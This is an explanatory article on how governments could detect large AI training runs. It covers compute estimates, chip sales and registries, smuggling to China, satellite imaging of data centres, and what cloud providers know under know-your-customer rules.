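# Tracking large AI training runs through chip purchases and cloud providers' records

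## What would a government be trying to see?

Compute monitoring is the idea that a government could learn who is training the largest AI models by tracking the hardware that training requires. Compute means computing power, counted in operations. A company can keep its data and software secret, but it cannot train a leading model without thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and a great deal of electricity. The companies that sell these chips, and the cloud providers that often rent them out, keep records, at least for billing. The question is how much a government could learn from those records, and how easily a company could avoid being detected through them.

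### Chips, clusters and the firms that rent them out

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used in AI. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for video games) and Google's TPUs. Operators link many chips with fast connections into a cluster to work on one task. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives examples of how many chips companies use. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 of the older A100s for GPT-4, and by July 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single installation in Memphis.

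Regulators have paid most attention to pre-training, one of several different jobs a cluster can do. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the chips process an enormous body of text in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the text a little better. The chips must share each update before they continue, so they exchange data constantly, and developers have preferred to keep them close together.

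Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, a procedure scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts can take much more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play Go against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate a move and about 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of more than 500 to one.

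Finally, chips are used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but popular products handle vast numbers of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. So most of the AI chips a government counted would not be training anything.

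Many developers rent the chips they use. Infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) is the business of renting out computing hardware on which customers run their own software. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business, and specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave sell much the same service. Meta and Google have enough hardware to train without renting, but most other developers rent, often under a long-term partnership with one of the big three. Renting puts a second company, the provider, between the developer and the hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal on the provider's position, comparing providers to banks, which already identify customers and keep records on the state's behalf. It would place the same duties on firms that supply compute only to themselves, because a large technology company could otherwise avoid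 them by calling its training "internal".

### Measuring a run

The size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes, in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers). There are two ways to estimate it. The first starts from the model:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for these only the active parameters count.

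The formula leaves out many details, notably the extra computation that long texts require, but it is still a good approximation. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed calculation that accounts for text length and gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

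The second estimate starts from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait. In practice, chips often wait for data to arrive from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that they achieve, typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training.

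The hardware formula is more useful to an outsider because the provider also has records of the number of chips and the hours of use. Parameter and token counts are often trade secrets that only the developer knows for certain. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators partly for this reason. They also report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, so a regulator with both estimates can use one to check the other. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both methods for developers who must estimate their own training compute and permit an error of 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

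A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. How many H100s would a run of 10^26 FLOP need to finish in 90 days?

NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the faster version of the chip with 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that sets half of the parameters to zero so the chip can skip them. Without sparsity, the peak is about 989 trillion. At 34% utilisation, each chip sustains 336 trillion FLOP per second. Over ninety days, or 7.776 million seconds, one chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so reaching 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 38,000 chips.

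Heim and Fist's paper gives a different figure of around 60,000 H100s for the same total, the same 90 days and the same 34% utilisation. It states no peak speed, but the other numbers imply one. Each of the 60,000 chips would have to sustain only 214 trillion FLOP per second, which at 34% utilisation implies a peak of about 630 trillion. That is lower than the 16-bit peak of either version on the datasheet. If the peak is 989 trillion instead, the implied utilisation is about 22%, which is poor but within the normal range. Sixty thousand is therefore a believable size for such a cluster, though it does not follow from 34% utilisation and the datasheet's peak.

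The table shows how far the answer moves when the assumptions do.

| Assumed peak (trillion FLOP per second) | Utilisation | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 989 (faster version, 16-bit) | 34% | 38,000 |
| 989 | 20% | 65,000 |
| 989 | 60% | 22,000 |
| 757 (slower version, 16-bit) | 34% | 50,000 |
| 1,979 (faster version, 8-bit) | 34% | 19,000 |

The last row matters because developers can choose the number format. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, and Erben and colleagues describe 8-bit training as promising. A government that looked only for customers with 60,000 H100s would miss a competent developer doing the same run on 38,000. It would also miss a developer that had got 8-bit training to work, which would need far fewer chips than that threshold.

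A developer can also vary how long a run lasts. Leading runs mostly last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues relay the view that they are unlikely ever to exceed a year. On the assumptions of the first row, a developer training for a full year could reach 10^26 FLOP with about 9,400 H100s, or with fewer of any faster chip. A government therefore can't identify the runs it cares about from the number of chips alone. It also needs to know the type of chip and the duration, and to make some guess at the utilisation.

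### Why a government might want to know

Most obviously, a government would be trying to see whether what developers report about themselves is accurate. Rules on large models have relied heavily on self-reporting, and Heim and colleagues point out that companies have growing incentives to obscure the facts. Erben and colleagues distinguish between understating the size of a declared run and not declaring a run at all. An independent estimate from hardware records can expose an understatement, but it helps with an undeclared run only if somebody was already looking at that customer.

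Export controls are another reason. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most useful for AI. A sales ban does not stop foreign customers from renting the same chips over the internet, and Sastry and colleagues describe identity checks on cloud customers as a proposed way to close that loophole.

A government would also want early warning of advances in AI. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) say in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned about an advanced new model from the public announcement, like everyone else. They argue that know-your-customer rules, which require providers to establish who their customers are, would let governments notice sudden advances sooner and respond faster. The customer records could also help investigators find out who built a system that caused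 an accident.

These purposes call for different information. To check a declared run, an authority needs a decent estimate of its total compute. For export controls, the total matters less than who ultimately controls the customer. For early warning, even an accurate record is useless if it arrives six months late. Erben and colleagues think that even the developer can predict a run's size with high confidence only once it has settled the final configuration and committed the chips, which happens two weeks or less before training begins.

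### Why watch compute and not something else

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could in principle watch any of these. Sastry and colleagues compare them on four properties: whether an outsider can detect the input, whether its owner can stop others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether a few suppliers control it. They rate compute high on all four. They rate data and algorithms low on detectability and medium or lower on most of the other properties.

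The ratings differ because data and algorithms are information, which anyone with a copy can duplicate almost for free, while chips are physical objects. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Two people cannot use a chip's full capacity at once, its specifications are public, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when they wrote, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

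The ratings are the authors' judgements, and the argument behind them is stronger for chips than for training runs. Sastry and colleagues concede as much. An owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though they know of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. More seriously, a government that has found the building still does not know what the machines inside are doing. To learn that, it needs the owner to observe its customers and report on them, which raises the question of privacy, and the owner has to be able to tell AI training from everything else that runs on the same premises. (Whether the amount of compute is still a good guide to how dangerous a model is, is a separate dispute.)

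### The claim

In March 2025, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, made the case for optimism briefly and with unusual confidence. It addressed the worry that governments would lose track of who had the chips if many smaller data centres replaced the giant ones. Forecasters expected that by 2030 a leading training run would need five gigawatts, about as much as New York City uses. Few places can supply that much power, so companies had begun to spread training over several data centres.

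Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on compute governance, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. The argument in the article runs roughly as follows:

1. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that can deliver the compute for a frontier model, even if one adds up all their sites.
2. A government could easily follow the chip purchases of the technology giants among them, whichever buildings the chips end up in.
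3. The IaaS firms already collect data on their customers' utilisation and network traffic, so they know who is renting large amounts of compute.
4. If a malicious customer divided a run among several IaaS firms, a government programme for sharing information between them would catch it.

According to the article, building in secret would not work either, because chips and suitable sites are scarce, even the smaller data centres would be too big to conceal, and laying fibre-optic cables between them would require large, visible construction projects.

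Each step needs its own evidence. The first concerns who owns the chips, but a dozen owners may have thousands of customers, so it reveals little about who is training what. It also depends on how large a run must be to count, since more firms have enough chips for smaller runs. The second step would show a government where chips went, but not how anyone used them. The third requires interpreting the data as well as having it, and a large customer may be serving a model without training one. The fourth describes something that would have to be set up, and the article covers it in one sentence, without explaining what the firms would share or how anybody would recognise two halves of the same run. The claim is also not independent of the research cited above, since Heim is an author of all four of the studies and essays on compute governance, and Pilz of one.

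According to the article, reinforcement learning may be harder to detect than pre-training. The chips need to exchange updates less often, so a developer can more easily spread them out and avoid the huge buildings and new cables that would reveal the training. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, told Transformer that this was all highly uncertain because reinforcement learning was less well understood than pre-training.

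## What do chip purchases reveal?

The argument Heim and Pilz made to Transformer depends on governments being able to track the largest technology companies' chip purchases, which they mostly could. Even outsiders with no legal powers can estimate how much compute these companies own, often to within a factor of two. But these estimates don't always show who is using the chips, because many developers train on chips that another company owns, and some buyers have secretly passed theirs on to others.

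### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers and then packages the pieces together with stacks of fast memory. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components lists wafers, packaging and memory as the three critical inputs. Nvidia often sells the chips to distributors or to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which sell the completed machines to the eventual owner. If the owner is a cloud provider, another company does the AI work.

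| Stage | Who keeps a record | What they know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | TSMC | How many wafers each designer ordered | Who will buy the chips |
| First sale | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | Number and type of chips, immediate customer | The final owner |
| Assembly and resale | Server makers, distributors | Buyer and delivery address | Whether the buyer keeps the machines |
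| Import | Customs authorities | Value and origin of the goods | Who will use them |
| Operation | Data-centre owner | Chips installed at each site | What a renting customer does with them |

A government could order all of these parties to hand over their records, and then match them. Outside analysts get much less information. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, which maps where cloud firms offer GPUs, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, three of them from the largest cloud providers. None was willing or able to say how many GPUs any provider had in any region. The providers treat those numbers as highly confidential.

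A chip sale is early evidence of computing capacity that does not exist yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker. Installing the chips can take weeks or months more.

### Turning revenue into chips, and chips into owners

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates chip sales from the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing hardware, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. It splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors about its product mix, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price drawn from press reports and analysts. For the Hopper family (the H100 and H200) in 2024, it assumes a price between $25,000 and $32,000.

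In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers outside China and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy because the researchers had already adjusted the model in light of Nvidia's sales figures. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that when they corrected a coding error that had inflated prices, the model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia said it had sold, so they raised their price assumptions and ended up with almost the original estimate. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better guide to how large such a model's errors can be. Across all chip types, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% intervals in which the upper bound is mostly about twice the lower.

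Epoch adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how that half is divided, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners averages their estimates, attributing 21% of 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google. Epoch AI then compares these shares with each company's total capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share to about 13%, because an 11% share would have meant that the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia fell in a year when Meta was clearly spending more on AI.

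Google's and Amazon's own chips need a different method, because neither company buys them on an open market. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC and sells the chips to Google. Epoch estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements about its AI revenue. It estimates the price of a TPU from the likely production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which get little coverage from analysts.

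Epoch AI found that Google's TPUs made it the largest owner of AI compute at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. A government that tracked only Nvidia's sales would badly underestimate Google's compute. It would do better to start with TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

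Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is good evidence that a few companies own most of the hardware, but the remainder is still large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts total deliveries by late 2025 at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, and 29% of that is more than 4 million. At 38,000 H100s per run, the smaller owners had enough for over a hundred simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. These owners include Chinese companies, specialist clouds and a category that Epoch labels "Other" and cannot fully break down.

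Researchers can also count clusters one at a time. Pilz et al. compiled a list of about 500 systems from public reports in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The list describes actual machines, each with a site and an owner, but they estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Coverage is especially poor in China, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds. From customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

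### The largest run a company could complete

To estimate the largest model that Meta could have trained with the chips it bought in 2024, a government would need to know how many it bought. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hoppers that year. Meta had announced in January that it planned to buy 340,000, but never confirmed whether it did. Epoch's 11% share for Meta, applied to its estimate of 2.7 million Hoppers sold worldwide, gives about 300,000. Even for one of Nvidia's best-documented customers, the highest figure is about 50% above the lowest.

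The hardware formula converts these counts into training compute. With 16-bit numbers and 34% utilisation, as assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. The last column shows a much more favourable case, with 8-bit training and 60% utilisation.

| Chips | Basis | 16-bit, 34% utilisation | 8-bit, 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224,000 | Omdia's estimate for 2024 | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
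| 340,000 | Meta's plan for 2024 | 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 600,000 | Meta's target for its whole stock | 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

Uncertainty about how the chips would run matters more here than uncertainty about how many there were. Every figure in the table is also an upper limit, because it assumes that Meta had installed all the chips, connected them well enough to work on one job, and then used them for nothing else for over three months. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, with about 6% of the compute in the lowest figure in the table. It also needs AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its platforms. A government could not learn from the purchase data how Meta divided its chips between these jobs.

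A ceiling can still rule out some large training runs. Even under the favourable assumptions, 2,000 H100s could perform only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is short of 10^26. A government could therefore ignore a small cluster, but it could not safely ignore the company that owned it, which might be renting far more compute from another provider.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that Anthropic was using 1.2 million. Both companies owned very little of this hardware. If OpenAI had used all these chips for one 8-bit training run at 34% utilisation, it could have reached about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, yet a list of chip owners would have shown nearly all of that capacity under Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others.

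Epoch could make the OpenAI estimate because OpenAI had disclosed how much electrical power its compute draws, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Estimates are less certain for companies that disclose less. For Google DeepMind, which shares its parent company's chips with Google's cloud customers and search engine, Epoch's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that a developer's total can change by 10–25% depending on whom that compute is assigned to. Even an exact total for a developer would include compute used for purposes other than training. OpenAI spent roughly half of its compute in 2025 on serving its products.

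### A register of chips

A registry would replace estimates of ownership with a list. Each chip would have an identifier, and its owner would have to report selling, moving or scrapping it. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed tracking chips this way as part of a system for countries to verify each other's compliance with rules on training. The chips would also save occasional snapshots of the weights they were training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of the run. The registry was meant to ensure that nobody had a stock of chips outside the system, and it would not have revealed much about training without the snapshots.

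*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, 2023) has a narrower aim. The paper, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US export-control agency keep a registry of chips and send inspectors to check a random sample of them.

Random checks are surprisingly powerful against large-scale diversion. If a fraction *f* of a company's chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* of them, chosen at random, the probability that they discover at least one missing chip is

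**1 − (1 − f)^n**

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 were gone, 37% of the chips were missing, and checking ten at random would have had a 99% chance of exposing the problem. If a company diverted only 1% of its chips, inspectors would have to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching it. They would also need to identify each chip by something the owner could not fake, such as a cryptographic key inside it, because anyone can copy a serial number onto a different machine.

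Without inspections, a registry could be worse than useless, because it would make a front company look like a legitimate owner. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company that had nowhere to put them, and that most of the servers went on to China through a chain of brokers. A registry would have listed this company as one of the larger owners of AI chips in the world, but an inspector could have discovered the lack of space just by visiting its premises.

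A chip registry would probably begin with new sales, leaving millions of existing chips unlisted unless their owners came forward. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth continued, chips sold before the registry began would make up about 40% of all the compute ever sold after one year and 16% after two. The gap would last longer for a single run, which needs only a small share of those chips. The 38,000 H100s in the earlier example are about 0.25% of the stock delivered by late 2025, so a determined buyer could assemble a large cluster from second-hand chips for years. The cluster would be slow and power-hungry by the standards of the time, but it could still reach a training threshold, which counts operations regardless of how efficiently a developer performs them.

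The best public figures on chip sales still come from dividing revenue by price, because there is no complete public registry. Nvidia carries out some inspections itself. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia's staff.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a government check where a chip is without sending an inspector. The most practical version relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

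An owner cannot make the signal travel faster, and ordinary network delays can only make a chip appear further away than it is. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near Singapore but not that it is in China. A late or missing reply might simply mean a poor connection, so for the checks to be useful, a government would have to treat a chip that stopped answering as suspect and follow up with an inspection. The scheme would also fail if someone extracted the secret key and answered from another machine.

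Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. An optional check helps honest companies keep track of their equipment, but smugglers will decline it, which is why members of the US Congress have proposed making location checks compulsory. Even compulsory checks would show only where a chip was, so they would not detect a customer in Beijing renting a chip in Malaysia.

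### How many chips have gone missing?

In 2023, Fist and Grunewald thought relatively few chips were being smuggled into China, but they expected the number to grow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's compute, roughly a third of China's, and comparable to all the compute xAI had at the time. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

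Epoch's researchers combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, they added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The public allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of this, and courts have yet to test many of the claims. Epoch's central guess is that about 25% of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. After these adjustments, the first estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

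For its second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of black-market dealers inside China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000. The similarity of the two results is mildly reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap anyway. Other estimates add little independent support. Epoch took much of the method for its black-market model from Grunewald and Fist's later estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the same CNAS work to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents.

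Even the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000, would be enough for seven simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP if a few buyers had gathered the chips in large clusters. Some evidence points to much smaller purchases. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. But the two biggest alleged schemes moved tens of thousands of chips each, and nobody has publicly traced most of them. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that illicit chips would go into private clusters, because a public cloud provider caught with them would risk its legitimate business with Nvidia. If so, no cloud provider could report on who is using them.

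Epoch's estimates of chip ownership leave smuggled chips out of China's total. These chips still appear in the worldwide sales figures because Nvidia sold them, so some of the compute Epoch attributes to other owners is probably in China.

### Looking at the buildings

Large data centres are difficult to hide, and an analyst can estimate their capacity without information from chip buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres uses satellite images of cooling equipment, which usually sits outside the building or on its roof because AI chips produce so much heat. Epoch's researchers count the units, measure the fans and use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

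Epoch estimates the power available to the computers from the cooling, then estimates the number of chips from that power. A building with 100 megawatts for computing could power about 48,000 Blackwell chips rated at 1,200 watts each, allowing for the other components in the servers. Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so the real number of chips might be between 34,000 and 67,000. A wrong guess about the type of chip would add to the error.

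The method occasionally produces large errors. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, and later learned that it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. To guard against such errors, Epoch compares the images with other evidence, such as air-quality permits for backup generators. The six estimates it had for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

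The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates and reports that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Images are valuable for this sort of check, but they cannot show the chips themselves. Heim and Pilz raised this objection in late 2024, arguing that it was hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from a photograph. Epoch's results suggest that they were somewhat too pessimistic about capacity, at least for the largest sites.

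Epoch AI's database of data centers has quickly come to cover more of the world's AI compute. In late 2025 it had 13 American sites with about 15% of the total. By September 2026, Epoch's *AI data centers* page reported 86 sites and 44%, and the December estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the remaining compute is probably in smaller or less conspicuous buildings, and Epoch warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. The 38,000 H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run would draw a little under 50 megawatts before cooling, by Sastry and colleagues' figures, so they could fit in the kind of building that Epoch is most likely to miss.

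A government could ask the electricity company for meter readings, which would show whether the machines were busy, but it would still have trouble finding out whose work they were doing. Epoch's researchers say that even with a perfect analysis of a site, they sometimes don't know who uses it, or how much of it, because cloud companies and AI developers often keep their rental agreements secret.

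## What does a cloud provider know about its customers?

A cloud provider knows about rental agreements that satellite images can't reveal. It needs to know whom to bill, which machines each customer has, and whether the machines are working. Most proposals for monitoring training through the cloud rely on the records it keeps for these purposes.

### Five kinds of record

Heim and colleagues sorted providers' data into five kinds. For each, they assessed whether providers already collect it and whether a customer could falsify it. A node is a single server, usually with several AI chips.

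| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes, for billing and to prevent fraud | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, to charge for them | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster-level telemetry | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes, to find faults | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at some cost in performance |
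| Node-level telemetry | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do, to improve the service | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot see it |

The findings come from public documents, including the privacy policies of six companies (Amazon's cloud division AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda), and from six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. This evidence is fairly limited, because a privacy policy lists what a company allows itself to collect, which may be more than it keeps, and six interviews cannot establish how common a practice is across the industry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates providers' billing records and metadata as "currently deployable" for monitoring, but it bases that rating mainly on Heim and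 colleagues, so it is not really independent support.

Billing records are the most trustworthy of the five. A customer cannot use a chip that the provider has not assigned to it, and the provider counts the hours itself. The provider knows the chip-hours exactly, but has to guess the utilisation to convert them into FLOP. Suppose a customer rents the 38,000 H100s from the earlier example. If the provider assumes 34% utilisation again, it will expect the customer to reach 10^26 FLOP after 90 days. If the customer's engineers achieve 60%, they will reach 10^26 FLOP after about 51 days, when the provider's estimate is only 57% of that threshold.

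A cautious provider could assume that every chip always ran at peak speed. If it used the peak for the right number format, it would never flag a customer too late. But after only 31 days it would flag the customer running at 34% of peak, and it would also flag others who would never come near the threshold.

Telemetry, meaning measurements of the hardware in use, could replace some of this guesswork. A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to the work done, so it gives only a rough indication of use. Counters inside the chips are better because they can record how many operations a chip has performed and in which number format. The provider could use them to find out whether a customer had got 8-bit training to work.

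It is less clear how many providers read these counters. In their main table, Heim and colleagues say only that providers "potentially" collect node-level data already, but in their appendix they treat chip and memory utilisation as widely collected and counts by number format as unusual. According to AWS's *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026), customers of one AWS service can see GPU metrics once they switch on an enhanced monitoring option. AWS may well measure more than this for its own purposes, but a government should not assume that every provider logs how busy every customer's chips were.

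Providers have good commercial reasons not to look at customers' code and data, which may be the most valuable things those customers own. Heim and colleagues describe a restriction that was partly a matter of policy. Providers would not access customers' data without permission except when this was necessary to keep the cluster running or the law compelled them. AWS now describes a technical barrier in its documentation, which states that nobody, including its most senior operators, can log in to the host servers, read the memory of a customer's machine or open its encrypted storage. Staff who maintain the servers must use a limited set of tools that log their actions. In slides for a conference on confidential computing, AWS (2026) adds that its service terms contain the same restrictions. These are AWS's claims about its own systems, but if they are accurate, a court could not get a customer's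 code out of a running machine simply by ordering AWS to read it.

AWS can still manage the machines despite the barrier. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes separate services that start and stop customers' machines and collect operational telemetry. AWS can therefore know when a machine started and whether it is working properly without knowing what it is computing.

Some customers let a provider see more, usually because they want help. *L4* (2025), a paper on diagnosing failed training jobs, describes a platform where software analyses the logs left by crashed jobs. One job on 4,096 chips failed after 20 hours and left 71 gigabytes of logs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) distinguishes customers who use a model on a managed platform from those who rent hardware to run their own. The provider could automatically inspect selected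 logs from the first group. Inspecting the second group's content without exposing secrets might require advances in confidential computing, which uses protected areas of a chip to prove something about a job while hiding the rest. A developer training a frontier model on rented chips would normally belong to the second group.

### Checking who the customer is

If a company founded a few months ago asked for 38,000 H100s for three months, any provider would want to know whether the company could pay. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what else the provider might have to establish under rules modelled on those for banks.

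The provider would first decide whether the customer needed a full check. Egan and Heim would base this decision on total compute, and suggested a starting threshold of roughly the amount used for the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. The provider can tell from the order whether a customer meets this threshold. Customers who want thousands of chips usually have to ask in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider can check them before training begins. A large order is therefore one of the few records that could give a government early warning.

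Other customers might reach the threshold gradually. For them, Egan and Heim propose warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and say the provider should cut off anyone who reaches it without passing the check. They expect few such cases, because most customers will be either far below the threshold or well above it. But because a running total never goes down, a company that served a popular model for long enough would eventually cross the threshold without training anything. A developer could also cross it without a single training run that large, since Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run.

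The new company would now have to give the provider proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number, and lists of its directors, board members and senior managers. The provider would also ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, whether the company intended to rent it to others.

The provider would then have to identify the company's beneficial owners. Egan and Heim take their definition from a US Treasury rule, which covers anyone who, directly or indirectly, owns or controls at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The ownership test alone would be easy to avoid, since five investors with 20% each would all fall below the threshold. The control test could still cover an investor who ran the company, but a provider cannot identify that person from a list of shareholders. For each beneficial owner it identified, the provider would record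 a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document.

Next, the provider would check all this against domestic and foreign government registries, sanctions lists and the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations subject to special export restrictions. Some customers would look suspicious without being on any list. Egan and Heim's warning signs include money from an unclear source, logins from a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than the leading models typically need. The provider would report these customers to the government and record whether it had supplied or refused them. It would also watch for changes, such as signs that a customer who had promised only to serve a model was training one.

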